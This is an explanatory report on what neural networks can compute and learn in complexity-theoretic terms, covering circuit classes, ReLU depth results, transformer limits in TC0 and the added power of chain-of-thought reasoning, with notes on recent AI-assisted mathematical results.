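# Complexity theory and neural networks: what they can compute, learn, and be proved or explained to do

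## Background: complexity classes, circuits and learning problems

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory, depth or data a problem requires, whatever the method used to solve it. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Complexity theory helps answer four questions about neural networks. What can a network of a given shape and size compute with the best possible weights? What can training find when good weights exist? What can anyone prove about the trained network, and how much computation would the proof take? And what can anyone explain about how the network produces its outputs?

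Answering one of these questions rarely settles another, because a network may be able to represent a function that training never finds. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, divides the field along similar lines and warns that each theory holds only under its own assumptions. For instance, an analysis of very wide networks whose internal features barely change during training may explain why training converges but not how features form.

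### Problems, classes and reductions

In complexity theory, a problem is an infinite family of questions, each called an instance. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time on instances of length n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The classes relevant here differ mainly in the form of the question, and one small formula can illustrate them all: (x OR y) AND ((NOT x) OR z), where each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true).

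- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Example: given a formula and a value for every variable, is the formula true? With x = 1, y = 0, z = 1 it is.
- NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have short, quickly checkable certificates. Example: does any assignment make the formula true? This is the satisfiability problem, and the assignment just given is a certificate.
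- coNP contains the problems whose no-answers have such certificates. Example: is the formula true under every assignment? It is not, and x = y = z = 0 is the certificate.
- #P contains the corresponding counting problems. Example: how many assignments make the formula true? Four of the eight do.
- Σ2p, the second level of what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy, contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for everything else, ...?" Example: can someone fix x and z so that the formula is true whatever y is? Setting both to 1 works. For large formulas, checking a proposed choice is itself a coNP problem, which is why these questions look harder than those in NP.

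A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. The usual way to prove hardness is a reduction, which for yes-or-no problems is a fast procedure that turns every instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B would then give a fast algorithm for A, so if A is hard, B is hard too. To prove B hard, one therefore translates a problem already known to be hard into B, rather than the reverse. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin provided the first known NP-hard problem in the early 1970s, when they showed that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability.

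All these hardness results are conditional, because no accepted proof separates P from NP. Computational Complexity (2026), a research blog, illustrates why such a proof is difficult with the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k points that are all linked to one another. Instead of searching for such points, an algorithm might compute the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes the graph and decide from the gap between two of them. That rule fails, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to exclude it along with infinitely many others. The only known general way to handle polynomial-time algorithms is to simulate them, and simulation is provably not enough for such a proof.

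On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a claimed proof, produced by AI, that VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for polynomials that Leslie Valiant formulated in 1979. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) explains that the statement concerns the permanent of an n×n matrix, a close relative of the determinant. The determinant can be computed with polynomially many additions and multiplications, but Anthropic's lower bound for the permanent is exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) operations, which is more than any polynomial and less than an exponential. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) adds that Anthropic's proof has passed three independently written proof checkers, that no full review by human mathematicians is yet on public record, and that the result does not imply P ≠ NP.

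The exponential time hypothesis is a widely assumed conjecture that satisfiability, even with only three variables per clause, takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic have each said that a model of theirs disproved it. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, an AFP interview, features Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams of MIT, who has long doubted it. All three are helping to organise an independent review. If the disproof holds, lower bounds on running time that assume the hypothesis would lose their support. NP-hardness results would be unaffected, since P ≠ NP is a weaker assumption.

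### Boolean circuits

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. Its size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way to the output. Depth corresponds to parallel time, because gates that do not depend on one another can operate at the same time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) argues that Boolean circuits are a better measure of modern networks than the older classification of languages by grammars, because modern networks also perform a fixed number of parallel steps.

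Each Boolean circuit takes inputs of a single length, so solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one for every input length n. Many theorems require the family to be uniform, meaning that a simple algorithm can construct the circuit for any given n. Without this condition, the circuits could contain hardwired answers that no program can compute.

This report uses three classes, all of polynomial size:

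- AC0: constant depth, with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs.
- TC0: the same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC1: depth proportional to log n, with AND and OR gates that take two inputs each, and NOT gates.

Parity, the standard test case, is a function that equals 1 when a chosen set of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. If the set is bits 1, 3 and 4, the input 10110 has three ones there, so its parity is 1. NC1 contains parity because a tree of small blocks, each computing the parity of two bits, handles 1,024 bits in ten levels. TC0 also contains it, because majority gates padded with constant inputs can test in parallel, for every k, whether there are at least k ones, and a further layer or two can check whether the count equals some odd k.

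Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that AC0 does not contain parity. If we fix most of the inputs at random, an AND gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a 0 and becomes constant, an OR gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a 1 and does the same, and the circuit simplifies layer by layer. Parity, however, still depends on every unfixed bit. Since majority gates would let AC0 circuits compute parity, AC0 cannot compute majority either, so it is strictly smaller than TC0.

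TC0 lies inside NC1, because a tree of two-input gates with logarithmic depth can replace any single majority gate, and NC1 lies inside P. Whether TC0 and NC1 differ is unknown; *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation as widely believed but unproven. Multiplying a long list of permutations of five objects is a good candidate for a problem in NC1 but outside TC0. Pairing neighbours in a tree solves it in logarithmic depth, and nobody has found a constant-depth method. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even TC0 = P has not been ruled out. Any theorem that a network cannot solve a problem unless TC0 = NC1 therefore rests on the conjecture that these two classes differ.

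For Boolean circuits with no limit on depth, the known lower bounds are weaker still. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the best bounds for comparable explicit problems were linear in n until Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed a stronger one in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication. The preprint contains an argument that checking a list for duplicates takes at least n(log n)^a gates for some positive constant a. Specialists have yet to confirm the argument. Even if they do, a proof of P ≠ NP by this route would need a far larger bound, one that grows faster than any polynomial.

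### ReLU networks and transformers

A ReLU network consists of units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs, add a constant and output ReLU(t) = max(0, t) of the result t. Units in one layer feed the next, and the final output is a plain weighted sum plus a constant. When the inputs are 0 or 1, such units reproduce logic gates exactly:

- NOT x = 1 − x
- x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)
- x OR y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

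The truth table for OR confirms the last formula.

| x | y | 1 − x − y | ReLU(1 − x − y) | 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A majority gate needs only two ReLU units. If s is the number of ones among the inputs, then ReLU(s − k + 1) − ReLU(s − k) equals 1 when s is at least k and 0 otherwise. ReLU networks of constant depth and polynomial size can therefore compute every function in TC0. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) points out that a proof that no such network can compute some explicit 0/1 function would also give a lower bound against all of TC0, which no one has managed to prove despite decades of work.

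The gate formulas also give a first reduction. Replacing each gate of the running example by its ReLU version produces the network

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) − ReLU(x − z)),

which outputs 1 on exactly the four assignments that satisfy the formula and 0 on the other four. The same translation works for any formula and takes time proportional to its length. So a fast, always correct method for deciding whether some 0/1 input makes a given ReLU network output 1 would also decide satisfiability, and the network question is NP-hard. The restriction to 0/1 inputs matters here. At x = y = 0.9 the AND formula gives 0.8, which is no truth value at all.

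A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector that also encodes its position. Each layer then applies self-attention, followed by a small ReLU network. For each position, self-attention computes scores by taking the dot product of that position's "query" vector with the "key" vector of every position it may draw on. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the position receives the weighted average of the corresponding "value" vectors. The ReLU network then processes each position separately. Both steps add their results to the existing vectors. To produce text, the model computes one new token from the last position, appends it to the input and runs again. In the version Kolaitis and Sengupta describe, the number of layers stays fixed as the input length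 n grows. Theorists commonly allow each number about log n bits of precision.

### Learning and sampling

Valiant's PAC ("probably approximately correct") model makes the question about training precise. Fix a class of functions, such as all parities or all ReLU networks of a certain size. An unknown target from the class labels examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution. A learner succeeds if, for every target in the class and every distribution, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same distribution. It is efficient if its running time is polynomial in the input length, the size of the target, 1/ε and 1/δ. A learner needs both examples and computing time. The number of examples needed depends on the richness of the class, measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class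 can label in every possible way. The computing time needed to find a good rule can be far larger than the number of examples.

In learning a parity function, finding only some of the correct positions does not improve accuracy. There are 2^n parity functions over n bits, one for each set of positions, and any two different ones agree exactly half the time on uniformly random inputs. A learner whose guess misses just one position therefore does no better than a coin flip.

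Measuring a rule's error rate is much easier than finding the rule. For example, the fraction of inputs on which a network answers "yes" can be estimated by averaging over m random inputs. The estimate typically misses the true fraction by at most about 1/(2√m), so an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, about 18,400 samples are enough to get within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many samples. The number does not depend on the input length, so 18,400 samples are enough even for 100-bit inputs, of which there are about 10^30.

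Sampling estimates the fraction of inputs that produce a "yes" to within a bounded error, which is a different task from the #P-hard problem of counting them exactly. If a single input out of 10^30 produces a "yes", the sample will almost certainly miss it. The estimate of 0% will then be accurate, but it won't show whether such an input exists.

### Worst case and average case

NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm for an NP-hard problem is both fast and correct on *every* instance. Any single instance can still be solved quickly, because some program simply prints its answer. Many large instances are also easy. For example, a formula that only joins a million variables with AND is satisfied by setting all of them to 1. A trained network is one particular instance, so the NP-hardness of a question about networks in general does not determine how hard the question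 is for that network.

Average-case hardness is the claim that every efficient algorithm fails on a substantial share of the instances drawn from a stated distribution. The choice of distribution matters. Finding a factor of a random whole number is easy half the time, because half of all whole numbers are even, but nobody knows how to efficiently factor the product of two large random primes on an ordinary computer.

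Cryptography needs average-case hardness. Systems draw their keys at random, so a guarantee that *some* key is hard to break would protect almost no one. Cryptographers use such hardness assumptions to build tools such as pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can tell from truly random ones. No one has shown that P ≠ NP would be enough to make these tools secure, and the assumptions are conjectures that new algorithms can weaken.

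Lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions, are a recent case. They underlie the encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Shortly before a US National Security Agency advisory of 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, for some of the problems behind two of those standards. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduces the company's statement that the method beats earlier ones only at key sizes far larger than those in use, and is much slower at real ones. Anthropic said that the result still lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while three companion papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA and two other US bodies saw no "immediate and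 widespread threat" from the recent AI advances. The NSA still told operators of national security systems to upgrade.

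## What a network can compute in one pass

A pass is one run of a network from input to output, through a fixed number of layers. With the best possible weights, what a pass can compute depends on how many layers the network has, how many units they contain and, in a transformer, how many bits represent each number.

### Depth multiplies linear pieces

The graph of a ReLU network with one input and one output consists of straight pieces. The number of pieces is a rough measure of how complicated the function is, and extra layers raise it much faster than extra units do. The standard example comes from Telgarsky's *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015). It uses the tent map

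t(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2),

which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. Now apply t twice. While x covers the first half of the interval, t(x) covers the whole of it, so t(t(x)) rises and falls once. The same happens on the second half, which makes four pieces. Every further application doubles the count, so k applications produce 2^k pieces, at a cost of two units per layer and 2k units in all.

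In a network with one hidden layer, each unit's output bends at a single point, so a weighted sum of m units bends at no more than m points and has at most m + 1 pieces. The tent map repeated k = 20 times has 1,048,576 pieces. The deep network produces these pieces with 40 units, while a network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,048,575.

Networks of intermediate depth need an intermediate number of units. According to Zhao, adding two functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, while composing them can multiply those numbers. Two hidden layers with a and b units produce at most (a + 1)(b + 1) pieces, because the second layer acts as a one-layer network on each stretch where the first layer is straight. By this count, a network with two hidden layers needs at least 2,046 units to compute the same function, and one with four needs at least 124.

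The shallow network also fails if it only has to approximate the function. The repeated tent map alternates between 0 and 1 at 1,048,577 evenly spaced points, so even a rough approximation should be above 1/2 where the map is 1 and below 1/2 where it is 0. With 1,000 units in one hidden layer, the network's output crosses 1/2 at most 1,001 times, so it is on the wrong side at more than 49.9% of the points.

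In this example, depth helps when we measure a network by its number of units. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that the benefit disappears if we instead use a norm, which measures the size of the weights. The 20-fold tent map has slope 2^20, so changing the input by one millionth can swing the output from 0 to 1. If we scale the tent down to half its height or less, applying it repeatedly adds no teeth and only shrinks the tent or leaves it unchanged. If the slope can grow only polynomially in some n, the number of pieces does too, so one hidden layer of polynomial size can compute the function.

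### Computing a maximum exactly

Telgarsky's example concerns the number of units, but some functions might also need a minimum number of layers, however many units each layer has. For approximation they do not, since one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. For exact computation, the test case is the maximum of n numbers. Wang and Sun showed in 2005 that every continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs can be written by adding and subtracting maxima of n + 1 terms, where each term is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Therefore, if some fixed number of hidden layers is enough to compute the maximum for every n, it is enough to compute every function that a ReLU network can compute.

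One hidden layer can compute the larger of two numbers, since max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x). Comparing numbers in pairs, keeping the larger of each pair, and repeating finds the largest of n numbers in about log₂ n hidden layers. One hidden layer is not enough for three numbers. Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured in 2021 that no network can do this with fewer hidden layers than the pairwise method, and Haase, Hertrich and Loho later proved it for networks with integer weights.

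The general conjecture is false. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, computed the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where the conjecture demanded three. Their formula is

max(x₁, ..., x₅) = ½(P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄).

Each of the nine terms takes two layers. For example, P₁ is max(max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂), max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄)). The first layer computes the inner maxima and the second computes the outer one. For the inputs 5, 0, 4, 3, 1, the five positive terms are 10, 7, 9, 8 and 7, the four negative terms are 9, 8, 7 and 7, and half the difference between their sums is (41 − 31)/2 = 5. When x₁ is the largest input, P₁ equals 2x₁ and the other eight terms cancel in pairs. The tournament does not use this cancellation because it never adds or subtracts maxima, although doing so adds no depth.

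In July 2026, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* extended the result to twelve numbers by computer search. In October, *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proved that two hidden layers are enough to compute the maximum of n numbers for any n, and hence every function that any ReLU network computes. The proof translates the problem into geometry. The maximum of n numbers corresponds to a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron and so on), and certain two-layer terms correspond to pyramids whose base is a parallelogram or its higher-dimensional analogue. The proof builds the simplex by adding and subtracting such pyramids, then uses induction on n to handle the flatter pieces left over. An AI system wrote out one of the paper's two proofs for the Lean proof checker, and the human authors confirmed that the formal statement matches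 the theorem.

This is consistent with the result for whole-number weights. According to Brunck and colleagues, an earlier lower bound implies that any two-layer network that computes the maximum must divide by all primes up to about √n, so its weights need at least about √n bits of precision.

The known two-layer networks are also very large. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives an explicit construction that, for ten numbers, uses 56 units in the first hidden layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second. The tournament needs about 30 units in four hidden layers. Smaller two-layer networks may exist, because the best lower bounds are far weaker. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) proves only that at any constant depth of three or more, the size must grow faster than linearly in the number of inputs. Adding depth beyond two hidden layers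 doesn't make any new function possible, but it can greatly reduce the number of units needed.

### One pass of a transformer lies in TC0

The central result for transformers is an upper bound. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that if a transformer has a fixed number of layers and represents every number with O(log n) bits, where n is the input length, then a family of Boolean circuits in TC0 can reproduce a single pass.

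1. Many steps involve only a few numbers at a time: multiplying two entries, exponentiating a score, dividing, applying ReLU. Each result depends on O(log n) bits. A function of c·log₂ n bits has a table with n^c rows, so a Boolean circuit with one AND gate per row and OR gates on top can look up the answer. The size is polynomial and the depth constant.
2. The other steps add up n numbers, as in the denominator of the softmax and in the weighted average of the value vectors. Suppose that each number is a whole number between 0 and n^c. A lookup turns it into n^c wires, of which as many carry a 1 as the number's value. The sum is then the number of ones on all the wires, and majority gates can count them. Negative numbers get a count of their own, and a final lookup subtracts.
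3. A layer therefore has some constant depth D. Stacking L layers gives depth LD, which is still constant because L does not grow with n.

The theorem holds for every setting of the architecture's weights, so no training method can make a single pass compute a function outside TC0. The bound is also close to tight. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Li and colleagues showed such transformers can compute everything in TC0 if the vectors may have polynomially many entries.

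Only the second step used majority gates, which it needed for long sums. Without those sums, AND, OR and NOT gates suffice and the class drops to AC0. Hard attention removes the sums because each position copies the value vector of the single highest-scoring position. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that such transformers stay in AC0 even if their numbers are arbitrary fractions. Constant precision also removes the sums, because an even average over n positions needs weights of 1/n, which round to zero in a fixed number of bits once n is large enough. AC0 is known, without any unproven conjecture, to contain neither parity nor majority, so neither kind of transformer can compute these functions at every input length.

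### Tracking five cups

Five cups, A, B, C, D and E, stand in a row. Given a list of n swaps, the problem is to find where each cup ends up. For example, swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2, then those in 2 and 5, then those in 1 and 5 changes the row from ABCDE to BACDE, then BECDA, then AECDB. If the swap of positions 2 and 5 comes first and the others follow in the same order, the row ends as BACDE instead. Because order matters, counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to solve the problem.

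This is a case of multiplying permutations of five objects, so the problem is in NC1. David Barrington proved in 1989 that it is also NC1-complete, meaning that every problem in NC1 translates into it by a very simple reduction. He built an AND gate from two rearrangements of the cups, α and β. The gate performs α, then β, then undoes α, then undoes β. It includes the two α steps only if the first input bit is 1, and the two β steps only if the second is 1. If either pair is left out, any remaining steps cancel. If all four steps take place, suitable choices of α and β leave the cups in a new order. The order therefore changes exactly when both bits are 1. The resulting rearrangement can serve as the α or β of the next gate, so the construction can repeat. Undoing a fixed rearrangement at the end gives a NOT gate.

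Each level of gates makes the list four times as long, so a Boolean circuit of depth d becomes a list of about 4^d steps. In NC1 the depth is proportional to log n, so the list has polynomial length. Any rearrangement of five cups takes at most four swaps, so tracking the cups is just as hard when every step is a single swap. The construction fails with four cups because repeating it soon yields only rearrangements that leave every cup in place. Tracking four cups is possible within TC0.

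If a fixed-depth transformer with O(log n)-bit numbers could track five cups through swap sequences of every length in one pass, TC0 would contain an NC1-complete problem and so would equal NC1. The claim that no such transformer can do this therefore depends on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1. The limit also applies only to a single pass, so a model that writes down the order of the cups after each swap avoids it.

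### Limits that need no conjecture

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit without assuming TC0 ≠ NC1. The task is function composition. The input lists several lookup tables and a starting value, and the model has to look up the value in one table, look up the result in the next, and so on. The paper shows that a decoder (a transformer in which each position reads only itself and earlier positions) with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for a suitable number of tables unless its width grows with the input.

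This theorem limits a different resource, the amount of information each position can pass on. An early position has to summarise what it has read without information about which entries will matter later, and a narrow vector holds a limited number of bits. The problem lies well inside TC0, because constant-depth Boolean circuits of polynomial size can easily compose a fixed number of tables. An unconditional proof was possible because counting bits of communication is much easier than ruling out every possible arrangement of gates.

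The restriction to earlier positions matters to the argument. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that a similar bound for encoders, in which every position can read every other, would imply new lower bounds for a class of constant-depth Boolean circuits and be a technical breakthrough.

Another unconditional result applies to Boolean circuits without negation. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026), in *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, study how a student's mastery of basic concepts determines mastery of advanced ones. In one version, layers alternate between concepts that require all of their prerequisites and concepts that require any one of them. Classical theorems show that, for each number of layers t, some functions of this kind require exponential size to compute in depth t − 1 using majority-type gates without negation. Transformers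 can use negative weights, so the bound does not apply to them. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary threshold gates can compute related functions at much smaller depth.

### Recurrent and state-space networks

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a stored state after each, so it takes n sequential steps on a list of n swaps. The five-cup limit does not apply to it. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so the network needs to store only which one is current, and a small ReLU network can compute the next order from the current one and the swap. But a recurrent network cannot process the tokens in parallel, which makes it slower.

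State-space models also carry a state from token to token, but each update is linear. The model multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a term that depends on the input. Linearity lets the hardware combine many updates at once, but in common versions, including Mamba, it also removes the extra computational power that carrying a state can give. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that these versions lie in TC0 too. Mamba's matrix is diagonal, so a long series of updates reduces to sums and products of numbers, which TC0 can compute.

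The diagonal form is a design choice, and a state-space model could instead use any matrix for each token. A swap of two cups can be written as a 5×5 matrix of zeros and ones, so such a model can track the cups exactly by multiplying the matrices. Whether a state-space model can track the cups therefore depends on which matrices it allows, not only on its having a state.

### Why stronger bounds are hard to prove

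An unconditional proof that fixed-depth transformers cannot track five cups would have to show that the problem is outside TC0 or use a weakness specific to transformers. Proving limits on ReLU networks of constant depth and polynomial size presents the same difficulty.

In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich gave a reason why familiar methods fail here. A typical lower-bound proof identifies a property that no function in the weak class has. In the proofs that Razborov and Rudich called natural, a random function is likely to have the property, and an algorithm can check for it reasonably fast from the function's complete table of values. The proof that AC0 does not contain parity is natural in this sense. It uses the fact that functions in AC0, unlike random functions, become simple when we fix most of their inputs at random.

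If the weak class contains pseudorandom functions, the property used in a natural proof would give an efficient test for distinguishing them from truly random functions, because random functions usually have the property and functions in the class never do. So if the pseudorandom functions are secure enough, no natural proof against the class exists. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed candidates inside TC0 whose security rests on standard assumptions in number theory. If those assumptions hold, a proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 will probably need an argument that isn't a natural proof.

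Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir connected the natural-proofs barrier to ReLU networks in 2020. They asked whether one can prove that, beyond a small constant depth, some function needs one more layer to keep the network's size polynomial. Such a proof would resolve open problems about threshold gates and so would face the barrier. They showed that very large weights help little, because a somewhat deeper network with moderate weights can approximate the same function, and Boolean circuits with threshold gates can simulate that network.

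Telgarsky's example avoids the barrier because it uses exponential slopes and a depth that grows with k. The barrier does not rule out proofs that exploit a special feature of a network, such as Chen, Peng and Wu's argument, which uses the order in which a decoder reads its input. But it suggests that progress on general fixed-depth networks will be slow.

### Fixed context lengths and experiments

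All the statements about TC0 concern inputs that grow without limit, so the theorem cannot settle whether a particular model can solve the five-cup problem. Real models have a maximum context length; Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. For any fixed length, the problem can be written as a finite table, which a large enough network of constant depth can store. A much smaller network might also be enough. Combining neighbouring steps in pairs reduces 256,000 steps to one in 18 rounds, so a model with a few dozen layers may have enough depth for every list that fits into its context.

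Experiments can at least show the input length at which trained models begin to fail. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to multiply lists of rearrangements of five objects. They used the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, so guessing is right one time in 60. To make learning easier, they gave the models the correct running result at every position during training. Without written intermediate steps, a two-layer model's accuracy collapsed on lists of 16, and a four-layer model's on lists of 64. An eight-layer model was still right 88.6% of the time at length 64.

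The team also measured how far into a list each model could keep the running result correct.

| Layers | Steps tracked in one pass | Steps that pairwise combination covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 | 4 |
| 4 | about 30 | 16 |
| 8 | about 110 | 256 |

The last column is 2 to the power of the number of layers. The models with two and four layers exceed it, so a layer must be able to combine more than two steps at once. Longer inputs did not extend the range for these two models, as expected if one pass allows only a limited number of sequential steps. The value for eight layers is less informative because the longest lists had only 128 entries.

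These lists were random, while NC1-completeness concerns the worst case, but for this problem the two are closely linked. Inserting a random rearrangement and its inverse between neighbouring steps, and merging each with the step beside it, turns any list into a random one. The original answer can be recovered from the random list's answer, so a method that works on nearly all random lists would give a method for all lists. He and colleagues go further and, citing a 2013 result by Miles and Viola, take it that constant-depth Boolean circuits can do no better than guessing on long random lists. This too can hold only if TC0 ≠ NC1, since otherwise some family of these circuits would solve every list.

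One control task in the experiments weakens their support for the theory. It uses a set of 60 rearrangements whose products TC0 circuits can compute at any length. The models without written steps still reached only 25% on it at length 128, because training did not find the shallow solution. Since models can fail where the theory permits success, the collapse on five objects does not by itself show that the complexity class is the cause.

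The same problem affects the test on larger models. He and colleagues described the five-object task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain of reasoning, no model scored above 3% at any length from 4 to 16 steps. Scores were just as low on tasks in TC0. A list of four steps is far too short for asymptotic limits to matter, so these failures must have another cause.

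Liu and colleagues provide a cleaner example of a gap between what a network can compute and what it learns. They trained four-layer transformers to compute the value at the top of a tree in which each node takes the majority vote of its three children. The transformers were right 79.7% of the time with 27 inputs and 68.4% with 729. A simple network given only the fraction of ones among the inputs scored 80.0% and 68.3%, so the transformers had apparently learned little more than to count the ones. When the training also rewarded correct values at the intermediate nodes, accuracy became nearly perfect for trees with 27 and 81 inputs.

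## What more steps add: written reasoning, padding and depth

A language model that writes a chain of thought, or intermediate text before its answer, runs one pass for every token it writes. Within a pass, a result from the last layer cannot go back to the first. Once the model writes that result as a token, the next pass reads it at the first layer and can build on it. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can therefore perform up to about T × L sequential layers of computation, and T can grow with the input while L stays fixed. This is why a model that writes down the order of the cups after each swap avoids the limit on a single pass.

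### One token per gate

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that T written tokens are enough to evaluate any Boolean circuit with T gates. The gates go in an order in which each one comes after the gates that feed it, and the model writes one gate's output per token. For the formula (x OR y) AND ((NOT x) OR z), with x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1, the chain is 1, 0, 1, 1:

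| Token | Gate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x OR y | 1 |
| 2 | NOT x | 0 |
| 3 | token 2 OR z | 1 |
| 4 | token 1 AND token 3 | 1 |

The vector that encodes each position also holds the type of the next gate and the addresses of its two inputs. Attention copies the values from those addresses, and the ReLU network applies the gate. The depth of the Boolean circuit doesn't matter, because every gate's value re-enters at the first layer. Each number needs only constantly many bits, and each vector needs about log n entries, enough to store an address.

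Because the position vectors contain the wiring, each input length may need its own weights. With polynomially many tokens, these transformers solve exactly the problems in P/poly, those with polynomial-size Boolean circuits. This class contains P and also some problems that no program can solve, because no single program has to generate the circuits for every input length.

### One token per machine step

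Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, constructed a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard formal model of a computer, using the same weights at every input length. A Turing machine has a controller with finitely many states and a head that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time, moving by at most one cell per step. Each token the transformer generates records the controller's new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. The full tape never appears in the text, so the transformer has to reconstruct the part it needs on each pass.

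1. It finds the head's position by adding up all the earlier moves. Attention computes averages, so at token i it produces the position divided by i.
2. It finds the symbol in that cell by looking for the latest token that the machine wrote there.
3. The ReLU network looks up what the machine does next, given its state and that symbol.

The second step is difficult because the stored value for the same cell changes over time. Cell 3 appears as 0.3 at token 10 and as 0.2 at token 15. Storing 1/i as well solves this. The pairs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.067) point in the same direction, so layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, can make them identical by rescaling them to length one. The dot product of two rescaled vectors is 1 when the cells match and less than 1 when they don't.

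For cells 3 and 4, however, the dot product is already 0.997, so an ordinary softmax could blend the two. The proof therefore assumes idealised attention that divides its weight evenly among the highest-scoring positions. It also assumes that layer normalisation can act on selected parts of a vector and that a position does not attend to itself.

### How the number of tokens matters

The simulation shows that t tokens are enough for anything a Turing machine can do in t steps. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved two limits. A transformer that reads n tokens and writes t more compares at most about (n + t)² pairs of positions, so a Turing machine can reproduce the run in roughly n² + t² steps, up to logarithmic factors. The run also needs only enough memory to store the t written tokens, plus about log n bits to compute a pass.

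If t is proportional to log n, the model stays inside TC0. A chain that short can take only polynomially many forms. With two possible tokens and n = 1,024, for example, a chain of ten tokens has 1,024 possible forms. A Boolean circuit can hold a copy of the model for every possible chain, check in parallel which chain the model would write, and return the model's answer. Li and colleagues used this argument to tighten an earlier bound by Merrill and Sabharwal, who had found no concrete problem on which logarithmically many tokens help.

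With about n tokens, a transformer can recognise every regular language, which is any yes-or-no problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading of the input. Checking where a cup ends up is one of these, since five cups have only 120 orders. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, linearly many tokens let a transformer solve problems it could not solve without them. It still cannot recognise every context-free language (the class used to describe nested structures such as program code) unless there is a parsing algorithm faster than any now known.

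For an input of n tokens, writing about n² tokens is enough to decide whether a directed graph contains a path from one point to another. That is about 100 million tokens for an input of 10,000, although a shorter method may exist. With polynomially many tokens, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for polynomially many passes is likely impractical.

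These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training will find them. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that gradient descent finds such weights for one family of tasks like the five-cup problem.

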